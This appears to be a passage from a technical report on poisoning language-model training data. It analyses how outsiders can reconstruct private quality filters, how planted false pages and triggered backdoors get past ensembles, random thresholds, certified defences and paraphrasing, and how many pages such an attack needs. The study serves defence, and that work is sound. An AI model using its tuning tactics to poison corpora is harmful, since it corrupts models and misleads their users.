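A filter's decisions can also reveal which examples the developer chose as good. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studies image datasets whose makers use a private collection to select public images. One common method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private one. Someone with a list of candidate private images can work out which of them would have produced the published scores. Information about the private collection also leaked through the list of selected images and through the finished model, though for the model the attacker first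 had to plant marked images in the public pool. The attack identifies private examples only among candidates the attacker already has, and it doesn't recover the rule of a text filter.

A released dataset is the best of the three sources, but one is rarely available when the filter is private. Developers who publish their data usually publish the filter too, and Meta and Microsoft kept the Llama 3 and Phi-3 datasets private.

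### Rebuilding a filter from its description

Some developers describe a filter without releasing it, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt that filter from its description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). The filter is a linear classifier that uses words and short word sequences to separate reference texts from ordinary web pages.

OpenAI had not released its collection of popular web articles or said where its books came from, so the researchers used an open imitation of the article collection and a public book collection, and added Wikipedia. They took 80 million words from each of the three and 240 million from a 2019 crawl. The rebuilt filter was 91.7 percent accurate at telling new reference texts from new crawl pages.

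That figure doesn't measure agreement with OpenAI's filter, which only OpenAI could check. Two classifiers that are each 91.7 percent accurate on the same texts could disagree on as many as 16.6 percent of them, if they never misclassified the same text. OpenAI's choice of pages was also partly random, so even a perfect copy of its classifier would not predict every decision.

Gururangan and colleagues ran such a filter on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers to see whose writing it scores highly. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher and those about sport 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher on average, but these last differences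 were each small. For example, a doubling of local home values went with a rise of one point.

The filter gave articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets almost the same distribution of scores. For English exam essays, the assigned question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. The filter rated essays about whether advertisements exaggerate much higher than essays about whether it is best to travel in a group.

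A rebuilt filter like this would tell the Tarvel employee which subjects and styles do well. It also suggests that filters of this type reward polished false text whether or not the developer keeps them private. What it can't supply is the exact score of a draft, because the missing details affect the result. The crawl sample matters as well as the good set, because both enter the ratio that Nait Saada and colleagues describe. Suppose an outsider has the right good set but a different crawl sample. The surrogate's logit is then off by

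ln(p_developer / p_outsider)

where the two terms are the page's probability in the developer's crawl and in the outsider's. If pages of a certain kind are twice as common in the developer's crawl, the surrogate overestimates their logit by ln 2, or 0.69. A page that scores 0.60 on the surrogate would score only 0.43 on the real filter.

Missing data is a common problem when reconstructing a filter. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes rebuilt versions of the filters for Google's PaLM model and for the web section of the Pile. One of the original book collections was no longer available, so the researchers used Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly old enough to be out of copyright. A classifier trained on these books may favour older prose more than Google's did.

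An outsider can make an informed guess about a filter that hasn't been described, because developers have used similar methods. According to Nait Saada and colleagues, the filters for GPT-3, PaLM and the first LLaMA all distinguished trusted texts, such as Wikipedia, from crawled web pages. More recently, developers have had a language model rate pages for educational value, which leaves more to guess if the outsider doesn't know the rating instructions.

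No published work appears to reconstruct the filter of a current frontier model. The closest example is a reconstruction of the GPT-3 filter, but that filter is from 2020 and OpenAI had explained how it worked. Anyone who rebuilt a current filter would have trouble showing that it matched the original, since they would need some of the original's decisions for comparison.

### What a finished model reveals

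If a developer releases only a model, an outsider has to infer the filter from the model's behaviour. One method is membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns it a higher probability than comparable text. A reliable positive result would show that a page had passed the filter.

But the test is unreliable when few of the crawled pages are in the training data. Suppose that 1 percent of a million crawled pages are in the training data, and that the test flags half of those and 10 percent of the rest. It flags 5,000 pages that the model was trained on and 99,000 that it wasn't, so fewer than one in 20 flagged pages is labeled correctly. An outsider learns even less from a negative result, because it can have any of the causes that keep a page out of a released dataset, and the crawler may also never have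 visited the page.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, argue that membership inference can't be scaled up to describe a whole corpus, because its errors accumulate and differ between kinds of text. They estimate the mixture of sources directly. They have the model generate text from neutral prompts, sort the output with a separate classifier, and correct for that classifier's known errors. For example, suppose the classifier recognises 90 percent of computer code but also mistakes 20 percent of prose for code. If it labels 34 percent of the output as code, the true share x satisfies

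0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.34

which gives x = 0.2.

With six broad categories, such as books and code, the estimated and true mixtures overlapped by 94 to 95 percent for three models and by 79 percent for a fourth. The overlap was 62 to 66 percent with 17 categories, and 30 percent for a model trained on 87 programming languages. The estimates get worse as the categories get narrower, and a single web page is much smaller than any of these categories.

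Other methods use files that come with a model, such as its tokenizer. Developers build many tokenizers by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring pieces of text, so the order of the merges shows which pairs were most common. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate that 39 percent of the text used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English. The model's training data may have a different mixture.

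*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to estimate how much of the fine-tuning data came from each category. For the network BERT, the average error per category was 0.046, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it was 0.104. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning to pick public web pages that could replace the hidden data. A news classifier trained on the chosen pages reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for random pages and 88 percent for the real data. The chosen pages have a similar effect to the hidden data but need not be the ones the developer used. For pretraining, an outsider would lack the "before" weights, because the model starts from random numbers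 that developers seldom publish.

Even a perfect estimate of the mixture would reveal little about how the filter scores a page. A filter that keeps the best-written fifth of all woodworking pages produces the same share of woodworking text as one that keeps a random fifth. The Tarvel employee would learn that the developer wants some pages about saws, but not which ones.

An attacker could still learn something useful from a model's output if its developer had used a public corpus. Mansour and Heckel generated text from three models, each trained on a different filtered dataset, and used their classifier to guess which dataset each text came from. It was right 89.2 percent of the time, almost as often as when it classified text from the datasets themselves. If this worked on a commercial chatbot, an attacker might learn that its maker had used DCLM's data, and could then download the filter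 instead of reconstructing it. But the test was much easier than that, because there were only three candidate datasets, each model had trained on only one of them, and none of the models had gone through chatbot training.

### Is a secret filter safer?

Keeping a filter private prevents attackers from testing pages against it quickly. The Tarvel employee's only direct test is to post a page, wait for a crawler to save it and a developer to train and release a model, and then try to tell whether the model was trained on it. Judging by Dolma 3, one round can take a year or more. Lowd and Meek's search needs thousands of queries, each chosen based on the previous answer. An attacker could post many versions at once, but would then have to rely on membership inference to find out which ones got through. By then, the developer may also have replaced the filter.

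The attacker can skip the testing and use a public filter as a surrogate. Su and colleagues found that about one in six of the pages that DCLM's classifier rated high also got a high rating from FineWeb-Edu's. If the second filter were private, an attacker who checked drafts against the first would need to post about six pages for each one that passed, compared with one page if they had access to the private filter. With no filter to check against, they might need about twelve. By this rough estimate, keeping the filter secret forces the attacker to post six times as many pages. That could stop someone who writes each page by hand, but it is unlikely to stop someone who uses a language model. The estimate also comes from pages that nobody had tuned to pass a filter.

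Keeping a filter secret protects it less when the developer builds it from public parts, such as DCLM's good examples or FineWeb-Edu's ratings, because a public surrogate then probably matches it more closely.

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar question in strategic classification, where people change their behaviour to get a better decision from a classifier. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) consider a bank that hides its rule for approving loans, so applicants try to infer it from the results of people they know. In Germany, campaigners collected credit reports from volunteers to work out the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Ghalme and colleagues also quote an earlier warning by Hardt and colleagues that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem" because information can leak.

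The price of opacity is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real one. It can be positive, which means the bank would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule. Even a good guess can cause many errors, because applicants change only as much as they think they need to and end up close to the boundary, where a small mistake about the rule changes the decision. As a result, the bank rejects some applicants who could have repaid the loan.

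This argument for openness doesn't carry over well to training data because it depends on honest applicants being rejected when they try to adapt to the rule but misjudge it. Hardly any honest web authors write to get into a training corpus, so a hidden filter mainly misleads attackers. The paper also gives cases in which hiding the rule helps.

The stronger objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't check a private filter. Gururangan and colleagues could show which text a GPT-3-style filter rates highly, but not whether OpenAI's own filter rates the same text highly. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing the filter's method and the sources of its good examples while keeping the weights and threshold private. Attackers could then build a better surrogate, but they still wouldn't have exact scores. Auditors wouldn't have them either, and could miss some faults that appear only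 when someone runs the real pipeline. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could trace the loss of technical documentation to a single rule only because DCLM's developers had published their pipeline.

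## Would ensembles, random thresholds or certified robustness help?

Hiding a filter makes it harder for attackers to test drafts, but it doesn't change which pages get through. A developer could instead change how the filter decides by combining several classifiers, randomizing the threshold, or looking for a proof that small changes in wording can't alter the result.

### One approval or all of them

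An ensemble is a group of classifiers whose outputs a developer combines into one decision. The developer can keep a page if any classifier approves it, or only if all of them do.

In an invented example, one filter passes 40 percent of planted pages and 70 percent of good pages, and a second passes 30 percent of planted pages and 60 percent of good ones.

| Rule | Planted pages kept | Good pages kept |
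|---|---|---|
| Either filter approves, errors independent | 58% | 88% |
| Both approve, errors independent | 12% | 42% |
| Either approves, errors overlap fully | 40% | 70% |
| Both approve, errors overlap fully | 30% | 60% |

The 58 percent is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, and the 12 percent is 0.4 × 0.3. If the filters make the same errors, the ensemble does no better than one of its members.

Even if the two filters make independent errors, requiring both to approve a page removes 30 percent of the good pages that the second filter alone would keep, along with 60 percent of the planted ones. The loss can be much larger with real classifiers. Based on the overlap that Su and colleagues measured, a developer who used DCLM's classifier and then also required FineWeb-Edu's approval would lose 84 percent of the pages that DCLM's had approved. If planted pages were removed at the same rate, their share of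 the corpus would not change.

Planted pages may also fare better than other pages, because an attacker can tune them to both filters. In the earlier example with two fastText classifiers, five of the ten replacement words gained 4 under both. If the Tarvel employee could find ten such words, the page would pass both filters. The search is harder because fewer words qualify, but someone with both sets of weights only has to check each word against both filters.

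A majority vote loses less good text. If three filters with independent errors each pass 30 percent of planted pages and 70 percent of good ones, a majority vote passes 21.6 percent of the planted pages and 78.4 percent of the good ones, better than any one filter on both counts. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes multilingual training data selected on a similar principle. Its developers look for documents that appear in several existing datasets and count each dataset's pipeline as a vote. A user can require agreement between three sources instead of two.

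The method assumes that the pipelines make different errors, so that agreement filters out noise. That assumption is plausible when one pipeline keeps a page because of a quirk in its rules. But pipelines that judge only how a page is written are all likely to accept a well-written false page.

In the earlier table of results from Rusert and colleagues, tweets tuned to other classifiers lowered the performance of a three-network vote by an average of 32 percentage points, compared with 22 and 37 for the two BERT classifiers. Voting clearly didn't stop the attack, but the researchers didn't test the three networks separately, so the vote may still have done better than they would have alone.

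### How NVIDIA combines its classifiers

Developers often want an ensemble to find more text, which favours the "any" rule. Nait Saada and colleagues found that no single set of good examples produced the best models on every benchmark. A developer who uses only one classifier may therefore miss pages that would help with some tasks.

For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues combined DCLM's classifier with their own two educational-value classifiers in four steps:

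1. Each classifier scores every page.
2. For each classifier, the developers rank the pages by score and divide them into 20 groups of about 5 percent each, numbered from 0 to 19.
3. A page's final group is the highest of its three group numbers.
4. The developers continue training a partly trained model on each group in turn, then use the benchmark results to merge the 20 groups into five quality levels. Only group 19 counts as "High".

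A page with group numbers 2, 4 and 19 therefore ends up in the High level, while a page with 18, 18 and 18 ends up one level below. An attacker can tune a page to whichever of the three classifiers is easiest to satisfy.

The three classifiers rated 9, 11 and 14 percent of the text as high quality. Their combined share would have been 30 percent if the ratings were independent and 14 percent if they overlapped completely. The actual share was 25 percent, so the classifiers made largely different choices, and the "any" rule accepted nearly all of them. A model trained on the combined selection averaged 59.4 on the benchmarks, compared with 58.0 to 58.4 for models trained on each classifier's selection. The rule therefore did not lower the benchmark average, although Su and colleagues only had the resources to try one way of combining the scores.

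A high rating also exempts a page from other checks. Su and colleagues found that heuristic filters and a perplexity filter removed 18.1 percent of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated high, so they applied these filters only to lower-quality text. In their test, this raised the MMLU score from 54.1 to 57.5.

This exemption could help planted text get through, because a page that reaches Nemotron-CC's High level skips the heuristic and perplexity filters, which are better suited to catching nonsense. Most pages from the tarpit Iocaine passed DCLM's classifier, and only the earlier steps of DCLM's pipeline kept them out. Many of those pages might still fail in Nemotron-CC, because it detects language and its High level requires a page to be in the top 5 percent for at least one classifier.

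### What a high rating is worth

Developers who use Nemotron-CC's quality levels give the best-rated text more weight. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes three training phases, the last two of which used mainly high-quality sources. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that its developers used the High level of the original Nemotron-CC three times, the next level once, and the medium level not at all.

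Su and colleagues also used a set of generated questions and answers twice. They had a language model read segments of High-level pages, write questions about the facts in them and supply the correct answers, then appended the questions and answers to each segment. A planted claim on such a page could therefore appear in training five times in its original wording and twice more as the answer to a question. The model had only the page as a source for its answers, and Su and colleagues did not check the rewritten text for factual accuracy.

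Rewriting would probably destroy a gibberish backdoor, as paraphrasing did in the test by Graf and colleagues. It is more likely to preserve the Tarvel claim, because the language model is instructed to keep facts and concrete details.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the same ensemble passed poor text that nobody had written to fool it. NVIDIA's researchers translated web pages from nine languages into English and kept those in the top two levels. After they started training the model, they found that some translated advertisements and everyday conversations had received high scores. Before releasing the dataset, they filtered the translated text again with a language model, which removed about 10.6 percent of the tokens and slightly improved benchmark results.

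The paper doesn't report whether one classifier or several made these mistakes. An ensemble that takes the highest score lets in a bad page if any of its classifiers overrates it. If each of three classifiers wrongly gives a high rating to 1 percent of bad pages, the ensemble can let in up to 3 percent.

### Rules that require agreement

*Judging Quality Across Languages* describes a stricter rule that requires a page to exceed a percentile threshold on all three of its scorers. The pipeline computes each page's embedding once and all the scorers use it, so adding another scorer takes little extra compute. But if the embedding makes a bad page look like a good one, all three scorers receive the same misleading input. Their rankings also agree closely, so once a page passes one scorer, passing the other two is probably easy.

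*GneissWeb*, which describes a corpus from IBM, combines the two kinds of rule. A page has to pass at least one of two fastText quality classifiers and at least one of two simpler tests. One of the simpler tests is a readability score:

score = (words + words of three letters or fewer) / sentences

A page of 100 words with 40 short words and 8 sentences scores 17.5, and a lower score means easier reading. The other test divides the number of tokens by the number of characters and flags extreme values. IBM's researchers added it after finding that the fastText classifiers and the readability score had misjudged some abnormal documents. Both tests have looser limits for science, education, technology and medicine, because good pages on these subjects are often hard to read.

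These tests can catch strange text that fools a fastText classifier. Ordinary prose should pass at least one of them, so a fluent attacker mainly needs to pass either fastText classifier. The researchers chose their rule by benchmark results, provided it kept about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. DCLM's stricter filtering left only 3.8 trillion, but models trained on its corpus scored 61.4, compared with 58.4 for models trained on the same amount of GneissWeb text. A stricter rule can therefore produce better text on average but still not suit a developer who needs more of it.

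### A threshold drawn at random

With a fixed threshold, an attacker knows exactly what score to aim for. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes a random threshold that OpenAI used to filter web pages for GPT-3. For each page, the filter drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with shape 9 and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the page's score. OpenAI did this to select mostly high-scoring pages while still including some unusual ones, not to defend against attackers.

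In the software OpenAI used, such a number exceeds x with probability (1 + x)^−9. Substituting 1 − s for x, where s is the page's score, gives

chance of keeping the page = (2 − s)^−9

(A textbook Pareto distribution starts at 1 instead of 0, and the rule would then keep every page.)

*The Pile* (2021) used the same rule with shape 3 and reported that it would keep 58.9 percent of the text at shape 1, 23.9 percent at shape 3 and 6.0 percent at shape 9. If every page scored zero, the formula would give 50, 12.5 and 0.2 percent. The reported values are higher, as the formula predicts, because some pages score above zero.

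The next table applies OpenAI's setting to an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus. It assumes that every page passes all other steps.

| Page's score | Chance of being kept | Pages needed for 250 on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 128,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 9,600 |
| 0.9 | 42% | 590 |
| 1 | 100% | 250 |

With a random threshold, an attacker whose pages score 0.9 needs little more than twice as many pages as with a fixed threshold that all of them pass. Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the number of pages needed by a factor of 16, so tuning pages to score higher is still worthwhile.

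The random draw makes it uncertain whether a single page will survive, but it hardly affects someone who posts many. Of 100,000 pages that score 0.5, about 2,600 would survive on average, and the actual number would usually be within 100 of that. The rule can even help low-scoring planted pages. The original Tarvel page scores 0.40, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 would remove every page like it, while OpenAI's rule would keep about 15 in 1,000.

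Repeated crawls can also give a page more chances to pass the filter. If a developer makes a separate draw for each of ten archived copies before removing duplicates, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one copy of a page scoring 0.5 survives.

A developer could instead draw the threshold from a narrow range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, so that low-scoring pages never pass. The attacker would then aim for 0.6, a logit of about 0.4. On the 100-token page, reaching that score takes about ten more replacements that gain 4 each. The attacker would need the same replacements to pass a fixed threshold of 0.6.

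### Proofs about a page's wording

Certified robustness replaces chance with a proof. For a fastText classifier without word pairs, the proof is short. Suppose the attacker may replace up to k words on a page of N tokens, and no allowed replacement raises the total by more than M. The logit L can then rise by at most kM/N, so a rejected page stays rejected if

L + kM/N < T

where T is the logit threshold. With ten replacements, a maximum gain of 4 and 100 tokens, the largest possible rise is 0.4. If T is 0, every page with a logit below −0.4 has a certificate, which means that no choice of ten allowed replacements can get it through. The Tarvel page just misses this, because its logit is exactly −0.4. A 100-token page with a logit of −1 has a certificate for up to 24 replacements.

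The certificate depends on the list of allowed replacements. If the list contains only close synonyms, M may be small and many pages will have certificates, but a real attacker doesn't have to use the list. If any word may replace any other, M is the gap between the lowest and highest contributions in the classifier's table. If that gap is 10, ten replacements could raise the logit by 1, and only pages below −1 would have a certificate.

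The proof also covers only replacements, so it doesn't rule out the earlier method of adding high-scoring words. A developer could extend the proof to a limited number of added words. If no word contributes more than +5, the Tarvel page can't pass with fewer than eight additions. Without a limit, adding enough words that contribute more than the threshold can get any page through.

Certified robustness guarantees that small changes to a page won't change the filter's decision. A planted page written from scratch has no rejected original, so the filter scores only the finished text, and the page passes if its logit is, say, +0.6. The certificate then guarantees that small changes won't get the planted page rejected, just as it would for an honest page.

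Stability is part of the problem when the planted text is a comment. If a proof shows that no short comment can change the filter's decision about the woodworking club's saw guide, then the filter can't use that decision to keep such a comment out.

A developer could use the proof against edited pages by raising the threshold from 0 to +0.4. A page that started at or below 0 would then need more than ten replacements to pass. But the filter can't detect edits, so it would also remove every unedited page that scores between 0 and +0.4.

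### Proofs for neural classifiers

In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the rest of the text, so one number per word isn't enough for a proof. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) describes two main approaches to certifying text classifiers.

Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each input can take if the attacker replaces words. It then calculates the lowest and highest possible output of each layer, up to the final score. If the highest possible score is below the threshold, no allowed replacement can get the page through.

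These ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose a network subtracts a quantity between 0 and 1 from itself. The true answer is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two inputs separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up over many layers, and the method may then fail to certify a page even when no allowed replacement could get it past the filter. Altinisik and colleagues add that the method requires changing the network's structure, which makes it hard to use with existing pretrained models.

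The second approach, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier. The filter makes many randomly altered copies of a page, classifies each one and uses the majority label. One version of the method replaces words with random synonyms, and another hides random words and has a language model fill the gaps.

The proof is easiest to follow when the classifier sees only the words that remain. Suppose each copy shows it 10 random words from a 100-word page. If an attacker changes one word, 90 percent of the possible copies hide that word and get the same result as before, so the share of rejected copies can change by at most 10 percentage points. For d changed words, the largest possible change is

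1 − C(100 − d, 10) / C(100, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. This comes to 48 points for six changed words and 53 for seven. If the classifier rejects every copy, six changes can't produce a majority for keeping the page, but the proof no longer holds for seven.

Showing only five words per copy extends the guarantee to ten changes, which can move the result by at most 42 points. But the classifier would have to judge a page from five words, and would probably reject many good pages or keep many bad ones. There are also too many possible copies to check them all, so the filter uses a random sample and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

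The computing time needed for smoothing would be hard to justify for a web crawl. FineWeb-Edu's developers needed 6,000 processor hours to score FineWeb. Scoring 1,000 copies of each page would take about six million, if each copy took as long as the original. A smoothed filter would still accept a well-written false page, because most of its copies would pass too.

### Proofs about the trained model

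Another kind of guarantee covers the trained model and allows for some planted pages getting through the filter. The developer divides the corpus into parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every answer. If each page goes into exactly one part, m planted pages can corrupt at most m models.

Each corrupted model can move one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. So m planted pages cannot change the result if the lead is greater than 2m. This holds whatever the pages contain, including fluent text written from scratch.

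To withstand 250 planted pages, the leading answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, so the developer must train at least 501 models. With exactly 501, all of them would have to agree. If the corpus has 10 trillion tokens, each model gets about 20 billion. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with one billion parameters. The developer would have 501 small models instead of one large one and would have to run all of them for every answer. To withstand 10,000 planted pages, more than 20,000 models would have to agree.

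Dividing the corpus by website would require far fewer models. Planted pages on five sites could then corrupt at most five models, however many pages each site had, so 11 models in full agreement would be enough. This might work against someone who owns a few sites, but not against a program that posts comments on thousands of them.

The proof also requires that a planted page affects only its own part. Ordinary deduplication could break this condition, because a planted copy in one part might cause the pipeline to delete the original in another. Voting is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because two models rarely write the same paragraph. The models would have to vote on each token, and the guarantee would require the winning token to have a large enough lead every time.

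### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds altered texts with their correct labels to a classifier's training data. The classifier may learn to ignore the alterations, but the method doesn't prove that it will. Altinisik and colleagues compared several methods by training BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They attacked each classifier with four programs that replace words, including TextFooler. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded, along with the time and accuracy for IMDB, the set with longer reviews.

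| Added in training | Success on IMDB | Success on short reviews | Training time, IMDB | Accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.8% | 62.0% | 79 minutes | 93.5% |
| Replaced words (three methods) | 49.2–59.5% | 56.1–57.2% | 1,494–1,601 minutes | 92.6–92.7% |
| Reviews translated to another language and back | 41.6% | 56.5% | 211 minutes | 93.4% |
| Small changes to word vectors (two methods) | 66.2–71.4% | 60.5–61.5% | 158–163 minutes | 93.2–93.8% |

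Training on replaced words took about 20 times as long as ordinary training, and around half or more of the attacks still worked. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that it makes the classifier more robust than the other methods do, but by their averages, translating reviews into another language and back worked better on IMDB and almost as well on short reviews. Translation is also much faster because it happens only once, before training. Changing the word vectors made the classifier easier to attack on IMDB.

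Training a classifier against one attack can also make it more vulnerable to another. One of the three word-replacement methods raised TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 80.6 to 86.5 percent. All three also reduced accuracy on unfamiliar text. After training on short film reviews, the ordinary classifier was 87.1 percent accurate on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.4 to 83.6 percent for those trained on replaced words. A web filter constantly processes text unlike its training data, so this loss could matter more than the small drop in accuracy on IMDB.

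The attack programs in this study could search each defended classifier for weaknesses. An attacker who adjusts to a defence in this way is called adaptive, and a defence that works only against text written before it existed offers little lasting protection. More recent tests on other classifiers suggest that an adaptive attacker's success depends partly on how much of the text the attacker controls. Li, Chen and colleagues controlled whole fine-tuning samples, and tuning worked well for them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, GPT-4.1 controlled only a short comment, and feedback didn't significantly help it.

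Adversarial training might fix a specific weakness in a quality classifier. For example, a developer could take low-rated pages, have a language model rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia, and train the classifier to give both versions the same low rating. This might reduce the advantage that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found for rewritten pages. The developer would need to check the rewritten pages carefully, because some may be clearer than the originals and deserve a higher rating.

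Training the filter on labelled examples wouldn't stop well-written false pages. A fastText classifier without word pairs can't learn to separate the woodworking club's guide from the version with the two kinds of saw swapped, whatever labels the developer supplies. A larger network could memorise that particular error, but it still couldn't distinguish the true guide from the false one if both were unfamiliar.

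## Which defences check something other than writing style?

A classifier that scores only a page's wording cannot reliably tell a true page from an equally well-written false one. A developer could instead check where the text came from, whether it is a copy, whether its claims are true, or how the trained model behaves. Researchers have tested some of these defences and only proposed others.

### Where the text came from

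Checks on a text's origin are called provenance checks. Graf and colleagues propose several against planted comments but did not test them.

A text extractor could split comments from the main text so that the developer can delete them or filter them separately. Deleting all comments would remove the Tarvel comment, but also readers' corrections and useful answers. On a forum, the users' posts are the main text, and DCLM's classifier was trained with popular Reddit answers as examples of good pages.

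Filtering comments separately from their pages would save more text. In the invented example, the saw guide scores 0.63 with the Tarvel comment included, but the comment alone scores 0.27. At a threshold of 0.5, a filter that scores the whole page keeps the comment, and one that scores comments separately removes it. But the employee would then control all the text that the classifier scores. Rewording the comment so its words contribute +1 each instead of −1 would raise its score to 0.73. Feedback from the filters hardly helped in Graf and colleagues' test, probably because each comment was a small part of its page. That would no longer be true if comments were scored separately, so a public classifier would be more useful to a commenter.

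A developer could also flag or down-weight pages that let anyone post without an account. In one of Graf and colleagues' counts, such pages made up 23 percent of those with comments. If the same share applies to the 3.4 percent of crawled pages that have comments, discarding them would remove only about 0.8 percent of the crawl. But an attacker can get around this defence by registering accounts or publishing on their own site.

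Another proposal is to compare snapshots of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Most honest comments also appear after the page does, so a new comment is weak evidence of an attack. The snapshots would be more useful for enforcing a delay. If a developer accepted only comments that were still there months later, moderators would have time to delete bad ones. Carlini and colleagues recommended a similar delay for Wikipedia edits. A delay doesn't help on a blog that nobody moderates, and it can't be enforced this way for a page that the crawler saved only once.

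Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how often a visitor can post, or moderating repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues found the publishing software WordPress on 85.2 percent of the pages with comments, so better protection in that one program could make a large difference.

People who run poisoning tools sometimes announce them, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers use these announcements to find sites to block. They found 173 candidate addresses on Reddit. Eight appeared to serve generated text publicly, and Common Crawl had stored such text from three of them. Blocking three sites is easy and works however well the text is written. But it would have missed 88.5 percent of the tool output that the researchers found in the archive, which came from two sites not disclosed in any post in their data. Blocking Poison Fountain's own address also doesn't stop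 its text from reaching crawlers through other people's websites.

### Whether the text is a copy

Deduplication compares pages with each other, so it can remove a planted page that a quality classifier would keep. A common way to find near-duplicates is to break each page into short overlapping word sequences and estimate

similarity = sequences on both pages / sequences on either page

Suppose two pages each have 100 distinct sequences and share 90 of them. Their similarity is 90/110, or 0.82, and a developer who treats anything above 0.8 as a duplicate would keep only one. If a language model writes the second page from scratch and the two share only 10 sequences, the similarity is 10/190, or 0.05. Both pages then stay in the corpus, even if they make the same claim.

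The archived output of the poisoning tools shows the same difference. The blogger's tarpit reused a small pool of pages, one of them under 13 addresses, so Common Crawl's 179 captures of it contained 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain writes a new text for each request, and the Nepenthes maze has a different text at each address. Deduplication would remove only 16 of the 525 captures from those two tools.

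A developer could search for repeated claims instead of repeated wording. This search wouldn't find Poison Fountain's output, because its errors don't recur. It would find the Tarvel claim if the employee had posted it on hundreds of pages, but it would also find every widely known fact about saws. The developer would still need a way to tell which of the repeated claims are false.

### What survives rewriting

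Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages to get cleaner training text. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects the four kinds of poison that Zhang, Rando and colleagues used in their pretraining study. They added the poison to pages that had passed all the quality filters and split the text into paragraphs of at most 225 words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

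| Poison | Pages | What the researchers looked for | Still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Question repeated after a trigger | 310 | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | Harmful content | 70.0% |
| Plain claim that one product or company is better | 300 | Claim | 65.3% |

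Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. It tends to remove random characters, which have no meaning, and word-for-word repeats of a question, which add nothing to the first copy. A false claim is part of the text's meaning, so a paraphrase keeps it. For example, "Tarvel saws never rust" might become "Saws manufactured by Tarvel do not rust", which is just as false. GPT-4o-mini's instructions were to paraphrase the text and did not include checking facts.

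The harmful answers mostly survived without their triggers. A model could still learn from them, but the attacker would no longer control when the behaviour appears. The developer would also have a better chance of finding the behaviour, because it could appear in ordinary safety tests, which don't include the trigger.

If 1.2 percent of gibberish documents keep their poison after rewriting, an attacker would need to start with about 21,000 to end up with 250. This figure is rough because only three of the 257 test pages kept their poison. For a plain claim, rewriting raises the number of documents needed by only about half.

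The triggers in this test were meaningless strings. A good paraphrase of a technical document should keep its file paths and commands. Rewriting would therefore probably remove far fewer of the plain statements that Hu and colleagues planted, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Rewriting takes a lot of compute because a language model has to generate the whole corpus again, which would be 3.8 trillion tokens for DCLM's corpus. It can also introduce errors into honest pages. Rewriting gives no protection if the original pages stay in the training data alongside the new versions, as they did when Su and colleagues added generated questions to web pages.

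### Whether the text is true

Code is the easiest text to check, because a program can look up whether the libraries and commands it uses exist. Poison Fountain's code does about as well as real code on such checks. Stricter checks can discard a lot of good code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues listed the names that appear in one half of The Stack and used the list to check names from the other half. The check flagged 61.5 percent of these genuine names as fabricated, because rare names may be missing from the list.

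Running the code would find errors that checking it against a list would miss. In Poison Fountain's program with the two swapped branches, every command is real, but a test that saves a value and reads it back would fail. Someone who knows what the program is for would have to write that test, though. The developer would also need the right libraries and an isolated computer, in case the code does damage. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend verifying what programs do but did not try it on a corpus.

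For prose, a developer could ask a language model whether a page contains errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the criteria that their human annotators had used on 322 Poison Fountain documents. They compared the labels with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The best model, Kimi-K2, agreed with the human majority on 80 percent of the documents. Given how often each reported a defect, they would agree on about 53 percent by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.80 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or 0.57. The lowest kappa for any model was 0.16. The three human annotators reached 0.92 with each other on a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

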